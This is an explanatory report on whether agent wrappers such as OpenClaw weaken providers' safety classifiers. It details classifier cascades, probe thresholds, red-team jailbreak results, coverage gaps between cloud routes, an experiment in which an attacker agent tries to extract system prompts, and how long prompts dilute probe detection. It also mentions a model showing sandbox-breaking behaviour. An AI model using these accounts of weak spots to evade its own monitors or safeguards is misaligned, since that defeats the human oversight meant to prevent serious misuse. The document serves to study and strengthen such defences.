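# Do agent wrappers around closed AI models weaken the providers' safety classifiers?

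## What a wrapper is, and which safety layers surround a closed model

An agent wrapper is software around a large language model that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and calls it repeatedly until a task ends. The model only turns text into text, and the wrapper carries out the actions that the model's output describes, such as searching files, running commands and sending email. Coding tools such as Claude Code and personal assistants such as OpenClaw are wrappers.

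Many wrappers depend on closed models. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers that training produces) private, so the model runs only on servers that the developer controls or licenses. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are closed in this sense. As the provider, the developer sells access through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests over the internet. It also screens those requests with classifiers, which are detectors separate from the model and meant to stop serious misuse such as malware development or dangerous laboratory work. When a request comes from a third party's wrapper, the classifiers screen text that the wrapper composed, and it is unclear whether they work as well on that text.

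Engineers call this software a scaffold, a harness or an agent framework. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and keeps track of its work. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes the scaffolding, which is the system prompt, tool descriptions and output format, from the harness, which is the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. "Wrapper" covers both here, since both affect the input a detector receives.

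A wrapper is first-party if the model's own provider makes it, as with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and third-party if anyone else does. Some applications combine first-party and third-party parts. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the company's software kit, which lets other developers embed Claude Code's loop in their own applications. OpenClaw can run on top of Codex, and when it does, it replaces the Codex prompt with its own policy text.

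Most of the examples below use the third-party wrapper OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant that the programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. It runs on the user's machine, and the user talks to it through a messaging app such as Telegram or Signal. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* explains that OpenClaw works with local models as well as with Claude or GPT, and that the user selects a model by writing the provider, the model's name and an API key into a configuration file.

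### One request, there and back

Suppose a user asks OpenClaw, over Telegram, to summarise the latest sales report and email it to the team. According to *Agent loop*, a page of the project's documentation, OpenClaw then takes in the message, assembles the context, calls the model, runs tools, streams the reply, and stores the transcript.

Assembly, the step in which OpenClaw adds other text before the user's new message, matters most for screening. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the wrapper writes its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, for every run. This prompt contains rules about when to act and when to stop, notes on handling credentials, a list of installed skills (folders of instructions for particular jobs), and the contents of files that the user keeps, including one for the agent's persona and one for its long-term memory. OpenClaw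 then adds a machine-readable description of each tool, with its name and the arguments it takes, followed by the earlier conversation and the new message.

An example printout in OpenClaw's *Context* shows a system prompt of 38,412 characters and tool descriptions of another 31,988, so a 100-character request would make up about 0.14 percent of the total. More than half of that system prompt came from one file of the user's own notes on tools, which OpenClaw had cut from 54,210 characters to 20,962.

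The model, on the provider's servers, processes all of this and returns either a reply or a tool call, a structured piece of output that names a tool and its arguments. Here the first tool call might be a search of the reports folder. OpenClaw runs that search on the user's computer, because it is what Anthropic calls a client tool, one that runs on the developer's systems. Server tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's. OpenClaw then adds the result to the history and sends a second request containing everything from the first plus the tool call and its result. A third request might add the text of the report, and a fourth the mail program's confirmation. When the model returns a reply with no tool call, in this case after perhaps four requests for one sentence from the user, OpenClaw passes the reply to Telegram and saves the transcript on the user's disk.

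More elaborate agents add steps to this cycle. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) model the cycle as eight stages, from perception and retrieval through planning and execution to reflection on the result. They note that simple tool-calling agents skip some of these stages.

By default, the provider's server handles each request without reference to earlier ones. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless, so the caller sends the full history each time, and the earlier assistant messages in it need not have come from Claude. The server therefore receives the wrapper's version of the conversation. But during tool use, the caller must return the model's reasoning and tool-call blocks unaltered, and models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation reject a request that ends in a partial answer for the model to continue. Anthropic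 is testing an option that keeps the conversation on its own servers, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

Wrappers edit the conversation history they send to the model for ordinary engineering reasons. A model can process only so much text at once, so OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary ("compaction") and leaves out old tool results ("pruning"). Pruning doesn't change the full record on the user's disk. OpenClaw can also hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which starts with a shorter prompt and fewer of the user's files. Plugins can change the prompt before OpenClaw sends it and intercept the tool calls the model returns.

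### Four layers, and who controls each

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes protections that range from policy writing through model training to real-time enforcement. When a request arrives through a wrapper, three safety layers belong to the provider and one to the wrapper's author or user.

The first safety layer is refusal training, in which the provider trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. A wrapper cannot edit the resulting weights, but the model still responds to the whole prompt, most of which comes from the wrapper. OpenClaw's system prompt treats a requested action as authorised if a tool for it is available. According to its developers, the prompt therefore does not ask the model to refuse in advance, give warnings or seek extra permission, although safety and tool policy take precedence over this general push to act. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed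 274 papers and concluded that a base model's safety training does not fully carry over once the model has tools, memory and autonomy.

Provider classifiers are separate from the model that answers. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, prompting some for the task and fine-tuning others. It can run several at once, each to detect one type of harm. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, they can also stop a response partway through. The wrapper then receives a message that marks the refusal and usually includes the policy area.

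Enforcement against accounts works more slowly. Every API request carries an account's credentials, so the provider can review that account's traffic, by machine or by hand, and restrict or close the account. An OpenClaw user normally supplies their own API key, so the account is theirs, but a company that sells a hosted wrapper may send many customers' requests through one account.

The wrapper's own checks are the only layer outside the provider's control. In OpenClaw they include a policy on which tools the agent may use, approval prompts for shell commands, a sandbox that limits what a command can touch, and lists of people who may message the agent. The developers chose to control risk through these checks rather than through the prompt, which tells the agent to act. How much the checks block depends on the settings. According to its security guidance as of May 2026, OpenClaw by default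 let commands run on the user's machine without approval prompts. The developers defended this default as intended for a setup with one trusted operator.

The wrapper is designed for "one trusted operator", so its gates protect that person from the agent's mistakes, from strangers who message the agent and from instructions hidden in a web page. They don't stop an operator who wants malware, because the operator controls the settings. Only the provider's layers are designed to guard against harm by the operator. Developers who serve other people can choose to add their own checks on those users. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests, for example, running a moderation check on each end user's prompt before sending it to Claude.

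### What a wrapper can and cannot change

A provider's classifier runs on the provider's side of the API, along with the model. The wrapper sends a request and gets back an answer or a refusal. OpenClaw is open source, so its users can change any of its code, but those changes don't affect a classifier running on Anthropic's servers.

When classifiers become looser for some customers, the provider has made the change. Anthropic does this for security research through its *Cyber Verification Program*. Organisations verify their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic then adjusts its cyber safeguards to one of three tiers, the lowest of which is also open to individuals. An approved organisation using the API assigns the looser setting to a particular workspace. Customers of third-party platforms that run on Claude can also apply, but each must link an account and enrol with Anthropic.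 The platform cannot pass its own permission on to them, because Anthropic requires separate approval for any service to outside customers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely, such as a general-purpose assistant sold to the public.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme that Anthropic announced in September 2026, lets a company keep its Claude logs in its own cloud under its own encryption keys. Anthropic, not the company, still operates the detection, as a Wells Fargo security chief stressed in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

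The wrapper chooses which model receives a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company sets safeguards for each model and policy category according to the model's capability. Sending a request to a different Claude model therefore changes which safeguards apply as well as which model answers. If the wrapper sends the request to another company's model, or to one on the user's own computer, the request does not pass through Anthropic's classifiers.

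The wrapper determines nearly everything that the input classifiers receive: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, which parts of the history are kept, how tool results appear, and how much of a task each request contains. In Anthropic's documentation, one category of refusal covers prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. Anthropic advises developers who run into it to check their system prompts, skills and tool descriptions for the wording that triggers it. This suggests that, for at least that category, text from the wrapper can trigger a block even when the user has typed nothing objectionable, so a wrapper can make a classifier stricter in practice as well as laxer.

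*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) shows how much an agent's input can differ from a plain chat message. It compares a short test question, which states outright that a company will replace the model tomorrow, with the input an agent might receive in the same situation. In the agent's input, the news is part of one email, surrounded by lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip. The paper is concerned with how the model behaves, but a classifier reading the same input would also have to pick out the relevant text from the unrelated material.

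A wrapper has less control over the model's output than over its input. The model produces its answer on the provider's servers, so a classifier there can check it before the wrapper receives it. The wrapper's instructions may influence the form of the answer, but the wrapper cannot edit it before that check. If the answer is a command, the provider sees the command and any result the wrapper sends back, but does not see the command run.

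### Three meanings of "weaken"

People who say that wrappers weaken classifiers can mean quite different things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

*Lowering* means that the classifier no longer runs on the traffic, or runs at a more permissive setting, as when a provider adjusts its safeguards for a verified security team. Whether a wrapper causes lowering depends on the provider's rules and routing, and can largely be determined from documentation.

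*Dulling* means that a classifier at the same setting catches less of the same harmful content. The measure is the false negative rate, the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses. In a hypothetical example, if a classifier missed 5 of 100 harmful requests sent without a wrapper and 15 of the same 100 sent through one, the wrapper would have dulled it. A count of blocked requests would not reliably show dulling, because a wrapper could cause both more false alarms on harmless work and more misses on harmful work, and the total might hardly change.

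*Displacement* means that the classifier remains as accurate as before on the content it checks, but the harm arises from something it does not check. The harm may come from a combination of individually innocuous requests, a step that another model performed, or the agent's own conduct. For example, the agent may delete the wrong files or obey an instruction planted in a document, while the provider's classifiers screen for malware and dangerous biology. Displacement is arguably not a weakness of the classifier itself, but it still exposes anyone who relies on the classifier for protection, and a more accurate classifier of the same kind would not help.

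OpenClaw differs from a single chat message both because it is an agent, with long prompts and many calls, and because a third party wrote it. If classifiers perform differently on the two, the cause might be agentic use in general. Only a test against a first-party agent wrapper, such as Claude Code, could tie the difference to third-party software. It also matters whether the wrapper is one that ordinary users install or one rebuilt for misuse, since the API accepts requests from both.

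The question is whether a third-party wrapper reduces the provider's screening, makes it less sensitive or displaces it, and by how much. The comparison is first with a plain request and then with the provider's own wrapper, for the same harmful aim, the same closed model and an account with no special permissions.

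## How provider classifiers judge a request

Anthropic has published the design of one of its classifier systems in detail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Why the classifier reads both sides

The design succeeds Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025. Both are named after a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted class in the treaty against chemical weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples it generated from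 the rules.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the model's answer as it came out, without the prompt. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's safeguards) from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent.

Classifiers that read the prompt and the answer separately can miss harm, because the meaning of an answer often depends on the question. "Yes, but use twice as much" is harmless after a question about soup and dangerous after one about poison. In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that the 2025 system missed some harm that was apparent only when the prompt and the answer were read together.

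They therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens (words and word fragments) in the context of everything that came before.

To compare the two designs, the team ran a bounty programme for red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each red-teamer looked for one strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight weapons questions. A strategy counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five questions, meaning that each answer scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half as many per attempt.

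Checking both sides of the exchange may not explain all of that gain. The exchange classifier was built on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small language model, while the older output classifier used an even smaller one, so a more capable model was also checking the answers. The larger model made the new design cost about 50 percent more to run than the old pair.

### From activations to a block

The production system saves compute with a cascade. A very lightweight check runs on every exchange, and a more compute-intensive one runs only on those the first check flags as suspicious.

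The cheap check is an activation probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies every one of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ stands for the activations of all layers at token $t$, $W$ for the learned weights and $b$ for a constant. The model already computes the activations to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier.

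The probe outputs a logit, $z_t$, which is a probability on a different scale. If $p$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, the logit is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A logit of 0 means 50 percent, 2.2 means about 90 percent and −4.6 means about 1 percent.

A single odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless text. In training, the probe therefore averages its logits over the last 16 tokens:

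$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If fifteen tokens in a row score −4 and the sixteenth scores 8, the average is −3.25, or about a 4 percent probability of harm. The last token alone would suggest near-certain harm. Harmful text tends to score high for many tokens in a row, which raises the average. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

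Training the probe is also difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe must give a verdict at every token, before it has seen the rest. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's estimate towards 50 percent throughout the opening. The team therefore weights each token's training error in proportion to $e^{\bar{z}_t}$. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then hardly count, so it can score the shared opening as harmless with little penalty. A confident false alarm counts heavily, which suits a system where one flag ends the answer. On a collection of about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, averaging and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

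When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the final score crosses another threshold, the system blocks the exchange. If that threshold were 0, for example, an exchange with a probe logit of 2 (88 percent) and a classifier logit of −3 (5 percent) would pass, because its final score is −0.25. The system would block an exchange with a probe logit of 0.5 and a classifier logit of 3, because its final score is about 1.6.

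Lowering a threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. The first threshold can be low because an exchange that crosses it only goes to a second classifier. In production, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic.

The probe keeps a large share of the final score because it makes different mistakes from the second classifier. The probe and a language-model classifier ranked the red-teaming exchanges less similarly than two language-model classifiers did. Averaging the probe's scores with those of one of these classifiers also worked better than averaging the two classifiers' scores. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights in these comparisons on the test data, which usually makes results look better than they are, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

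The cascade's second classifier never reads an exchange that the probe lets through, so the system misses everything the probe misses. This matters for wrappers because the probe's input is the model's activations as the model processes the entire prompt, including everything the wrapper added.

### How well it works

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. One, called "last generation", is their version of the 2025 pair. Another, the two-stage cascade, uses a small language model instead of a probe for the first check.

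| System | Classifier computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found / attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Flag rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

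The clearest gain is lower cost. Anthropic says the production system adds roughly 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, which makes it practical to screen all traffic.

The 0.05 percent flag rate comes from a trial between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system ran on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode, scoring exchanges without acting on them. Anthropic compares it with the 0.38 percent reported for the original 2025 system, a drop of 87 percent. Against the 0.073 percent in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems flagged less than the final one. Anthropic's announcement also describes 0.05 percent as a rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that were flagged. Under their definition, the rate includes correct flags and does not measure how much harm got through.

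Evidence on misses comes from the red-teaming. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the production system, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no strategy that worked on all eight questions. This is a good result, but the counts are small. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. That calculation assumes independent attempts, but red-teamers build on their earlier ones. The team also changed the bounty rules and the questions partway through the series. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks (strategies that work on most or all of the target questions) for the two-stage cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

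The main limitation of the published miss rates for wrappers is that they describe chat-style attacks on a narrow set of questions, so they may or may not hold for an agent. The team used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to help set the thresholds of the first three systems, and every red-teaming question concerned weapons of mass destruction. When they compared probes with other classifiers, they cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. At the usual estimate of four characters per token, OpenClaw's example prompt of about 70,000 characters would fill most of that before the user had typed anything.

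The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has examined, according to the UK government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the strongest safeguards now take longer to break for certain categories of request. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against what it calls the best defended systems.

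The institute also tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with new cybersecurity classifiers. SC Media reports that the testers got past the safeguards for single questions within a few hours and for multi-step tool use after about two days, but did not complete a long malicious task. The institute said the results were interim and came from a short testing period, and warned against using the time taken to measure the safeguards' robustness. This test is more relevant here than the bounty programme because it involved agentic tool use, but it did not compare wrappers.

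### Which harms the classifiers cover

A classifier can only detect what its developer trained it to detect. Anthropic lists five policy categories for its blocks: cyber harm such as malware or exploit development, biological harm such as dangerous laboratory methods, work on competing AI models, attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and "general harms", which covers other parts of the usage policy. Some refusals have no category.

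The category for competing models exists partly because the commercial terms restrict such work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also cites the risk of speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. According to the card, all of Anthropic's recent frontier models already ran blocking classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and Fable 5 added broader ones for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, AI development and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs).

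Anthropic has published the most detail about the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups for Fable 5:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware, other malware and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and exploit development, which professionals do legitimately but which resembles an attack. Anthropic blocks these too, until it can better confine access to legitimate users.
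- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests and block a large fraction.
- **Benign use**, such as secure coding, debugging and log analysis. Any block here is probably a false positive.

The cyber classifiers don't cover some other activities, including fraud and scams that involve no malware, theft of cryptocurrency wallets, cheating in games, and web scraping. Separate classifiers cover some of these, and Anthropic considers others harmless. Someone who asks an agent to write scam emails may therefore encounter the model's refusal training or a classifier for general harms, but not the elaborate cyber screening. Coverage is deep for a few severe harms, but it is much less clear from what Anthropic has published how deep it is elsewhere.

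Anthropic's classifiers block some low-risk requests because the company sets the threshold with a "safety margin", so that a request must look clearly safe to pass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows how quickly the boundary between allowed and blocked requests can move. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers reported a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access, trained a new classifier and restored the model on 1 July. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

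Later releases again changed which requests are blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, says that the model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with Fable carrying the strong safeguards that allow general release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with blocks falling about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology.

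Anthropic considers the Fable 5.2 safeguards as robust as before, which would mean that most of the blocks that disappeared were false alarms. A lower block count alone cannot establish this. The figures also come from Anthropic's own products (claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork), and Fable 5.2 could block requests from third-party wrappers at a quite different rate.

The 0.05 percent flag rate does not apply to Fable because it comes from a narrower system on a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect high rates of fallback (sending a blocked request to another model) for routine cybersecurity tasks on Fable 5 and 5.1. Fable's classifiers also block such a large fraction of dual-use biology, including drug design, that Anthropic advises professional biologists against using the model for research.

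According to the same help page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. They therefore also check the text that a wrapper adds.

### OpenAI's risk thresholds

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted API requests by level of risk. According to its developer guide, if an organisation repeatedly sends requests rated high-risk, the API returns an error and OpenAI emails a warning. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5.

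OpenAI can also delay or block a single response. Normally a streamed answer appears piece by piece as the model writes it. If a user may be violating policy, OpenAI may hold the stream back while it runs further checks, and if the answer fails them, the user sees none of it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's system as also having two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether the content relates to a sensitive topic such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the content only if it does. Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreak attempts instead of sensitive topics.

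OpenAI's guide is also narrow, applying these restrictions only to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It still describes the process in terms of GPT-5, although its sample code calls a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI reserves the right to change the criteria with new releases. The guide refers developers to separate safety guidance for fine-tuned models and for agents that operate a computer.

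Anthropic's published procedures emphasize the individual exchange, which its classifiers can block within seconds, while OpenAI's emphasize the pattern of requests from one customer. A wrapper company whose users repeatedly trigger OpenAI's thresholds could therefore lose access to the model for all of them.

### Which routes the classifiers cover

A wrapper can reach Claude directly through Anthropic's API or through a cloud company that resells access. If the classifiers ran only on some of these routes, requests sent through the others would get less screening.

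For developers who access Claude directly through Anthropic, the company has run classifiers on streamed responses since the Claude 4 models. It lists the feature as "always on" for both ordinary API requests and Managed Agents, which run on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Classifier blocks differ from the model's own refusals, which arrive as normal text. Developers can choose how to handle a block, but the documentation describes no setting that turns the classifiers off.

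Anthropic's own apps also run the safety classifiers. According to Anthropic, the classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and 5.1, and blocked requests switch to another model in the same way on the web, on mobile and in Claude Code. On the API, the developer has to set up that switch. The switch affects what the user sees after a block, but not whether the classifier runs.

The evidence for the cloud platforms varies in quality:

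- **Amazon Bedrock.** AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* includes a sample response in which a cyber classifier has blocked a request to Fable 5 under Anthropic's usage policy. The AWS launch announcement for the model likewise states that it comes with safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health.
- **Google Cloud.** Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* refers to filters that Anthropic ships with its models. Google adds a classifier of its own for images that may show child sexual abuse. It checks the images in a request and ignores the model's output.
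- **Microsoft Foundry.** Here the evidence is indirect. Anthropic lets verified security teams apply for looser cyber safeguards on Foundry, which implies that the standard ones run there.

The routes are not identical, however. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier on 6 August 2026, the new version went first to its own apps and platform, with Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI, Foundry and the AWS version of Anthropic's platform to follow. In the meantime, an older classifier could check the same request to the same model on one route than on another. As of October, Bedrock also did not support human review of automated safety flags, which affects the slower enforcement against accounts more than the immediate block. Anthropic describes its comparison of uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material as a feature of its first-party products, so a third-party wrapper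 may not get this check.

These differences come from the provider and the platform. A wrapper can take advantage of them only by choosing a route, and first-party software can do some of the same, since Claude Code also works through Bedrock and Google Cloud. Based on the companies' own documentation, a third-party wrapper does not switch off or loosen Anthropic's severe-harm classifiers for an ordinary account using the same model and route, so it does not weaken them in the first sense of the word. A stronger test would send identical requests through each route and compare which ones are blocked.

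Some providers let developers adjust general content filters. Google's Gemini API and Microsoft's Azure both filter material such as hate speech and sexual content, and developers can make these filters more permissive within limits the provider sets. If a wrapper ships with a permissive setting as its default, everyone who installs it and leaves the setting alone gets weaker filtering, probably without knowing it. This lowers the provider's protection against everyday harmful content, but it doesn't affect the classifiers that guard against weapons or malware. Someone assessing a wrapper built on Gemini or Azure would need to check the settings it sends with each request.

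## How a wrapper's formatting and long prompts affect detection

A content filter can react differently to the same task depending on how a wrapper formats the request, even if the filter's settings stay the same. Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found an example in 2026 when it compared two wrappers.

### The same attacks through two wrappers

Lasso built an agent that attacks other AI applications and ran it in two wrappers, LangChain's open-source framework deepagents and the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for embedding Claude Code's loop in other software. According to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model*, Lasso tested five models as the attacker: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Grok 4, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their targets were simulated applications in finance, law, healthcare, customer support and education. In each of the 20 tasks,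 the attacker tried to make an application reveal its system prompt, disclose sensitive information or produce harmful content. Each model tried each task five times in each wrapper, for a total of 1,000 runs.

The attacker's instructions, tools and targets stayed the same throughout. Lasso hosted all five models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and sent every request through one gateway, so the same Azure content filter, at a relaxed setting, screened all of them.

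On four of the tasks, the filter blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attempts through deepagents but none through the Claude Agent SDK. One task was to extract a patient's social security number, two were to extract confidential legal data, and one was to obtain advice on insider trading.

The two wrappers built quite different requests from the same instructions. deepagents put Lasso's system prompt first, then added 7,041 characters of its own on conduct, planning, file tools and sub-agents. The Claude Agent SDK put a 148-character line about the agent's identity before Lasso's prompt and described most of its capabilities in tool schemas, the machine-readable tool descriptions that accompany a prompt. These schemas totaled 28,595 characters, including 9,114 for a single planning tool. In total, deepagents sent about 37,000 characters and the Claude Agent SDK about 40,000, so length probably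 doesn't explain the blocks.

Layout may explain these results, but too many things changed at once to be sure. The wrappers divided text differently between the system prompt and the tool schemas, and they also formatted the body of the web request differently. The Claude Agent SDK uses Anthropic's request format, so the gateway had to translate its requests for GPT-5.4. Translation caused serious trouble for at least one model, Kimi K2.6, which averaged 14.3 turns per attack in deepagents but 1.0 in the Claude Agent SDK, where most of its attacks ended almost immediately. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, the one attacker that needed no translation, had nearly the same success rate in both wrappers. Translation may therefore also have changed what the filter received from GPT-5.4.

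The sample is also smaller than 1,000 runs suggests, because five near-copies of a task add little information about other tasks. The filter blocked practically all 20 deepagents runs on those four tasks (five runs each), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap on those four. But even if neither layout were more prone to blocks in general, all four differences would go in the same direction one time in eight. Every task was an attack, so it is unclear whether the filter was more accurate on requests from deepagents or just more likely to block anything in that format.

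The result doesn't fit the idea that third-party wrappers weaken screening, because the open-source wrapper triggered more blocks. But neither wrapper was first-party, since OpenAI made the model, Microsoft ran the filter and Anthropic made the SDK. The filter was also adjustable and general-purpose, so the result may not apply to the classifiers that guard against weapons and malware.

Lasso has a commercial interest in its conclusion. Its engineer Michael Sromin told TechTalks that defences should judge intent across a whole conversation instead of one message at a time. Lasso sells such a defence, which analyses an agent's full session history, according to Help Net Security's *Lasso’s Intent Deputy secures AI agents through real-time behavioral intent analysis* (2026). It also sells automated attack testing that can turn a finding into an active guardrail, as Elkaim (2026) explains in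 *Introducing Lasso's Expanded Automated AI Red Teaming* on Lasso's site. An independent repeat would be useful, though Lasso's commercial interest is no reason to doubt the block counts.

### How a long prompt dilutes a short passage

Both of Lasso's wrappers sent far more text than a plain chat message contains, and length can affect detection whatever the layout. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this effect. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of one middle layer of a Gemini model. They used short training examples, then tested the probes on both short and very long prompts.

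Their simplest probe, a linear one, scored every token and averaged the scores over the whole prompt. It missed 13.69 percent of short attacks and 99.13 percent of long ones.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the probe gives each of 50 tokens in a harmful passage a score of +8 and every other token a score of −1. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, the average is

$$\bar{z}(n) = \frac{50 \times 8 + (n-50)\times(-1)}{n} = \frac{450}{n} - 1$$

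In a 100-token prompt, the average is 3.5, which corresponds to a 97 percent probability of harm. In a 10,000-token prompt, it is about −0.96, or 28 percent. A prompt with no harmful passage would score −1, or 27 percent, so the passage barely changes the score. If the probe flagged everything above 0, it would miss the passage in any prompt longer than 450 tokens. OpenClaw's example prompt is far longer, at about 17,600 tokens, assuming four characters per token.

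An attention probe uses a weighted average instead of a plain one and learns which tokens should count for more. This helps, but the weights always add up to 1, so enough harmless text can still outweigh the harmful passage. If each harmful token in the example counted 100 times as much as an ordinary token, the weighted average would be about 2.0 at 10,000 tokens and −0.95 at 900,000. In the DeepMind tests, the attention probe missed 9.98 percent of short attacks and 87.88 percent of long ones.

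Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that score small parts of the prompt separately and keep the highest score. The one they selected for further tests moves a ten-token window along the prompt and takes a weighted average at each position. In the example, a window inside the harmful passage averages 8 however long the prompt is. The selected probe missed 8.58 percent of short attacks and 3.03 percent of long ones.

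The drawback of a maximum is that more text gives more chances for a false alarm. A 100-token prompt contains 91 ten-token windows and a 10,000-token prompt contains 9,991. Suppose each harmless window had a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. The false positive rate would then rise from 0.09 percent to about 9.5 percent, and a 900,000-token prompt would almost always trigger the probe. Real windows overlap, so their errors are not independent, but some of the redesigned probes did have this problem badly:

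| Detector tested by Kramár and colleagues | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole prompt | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
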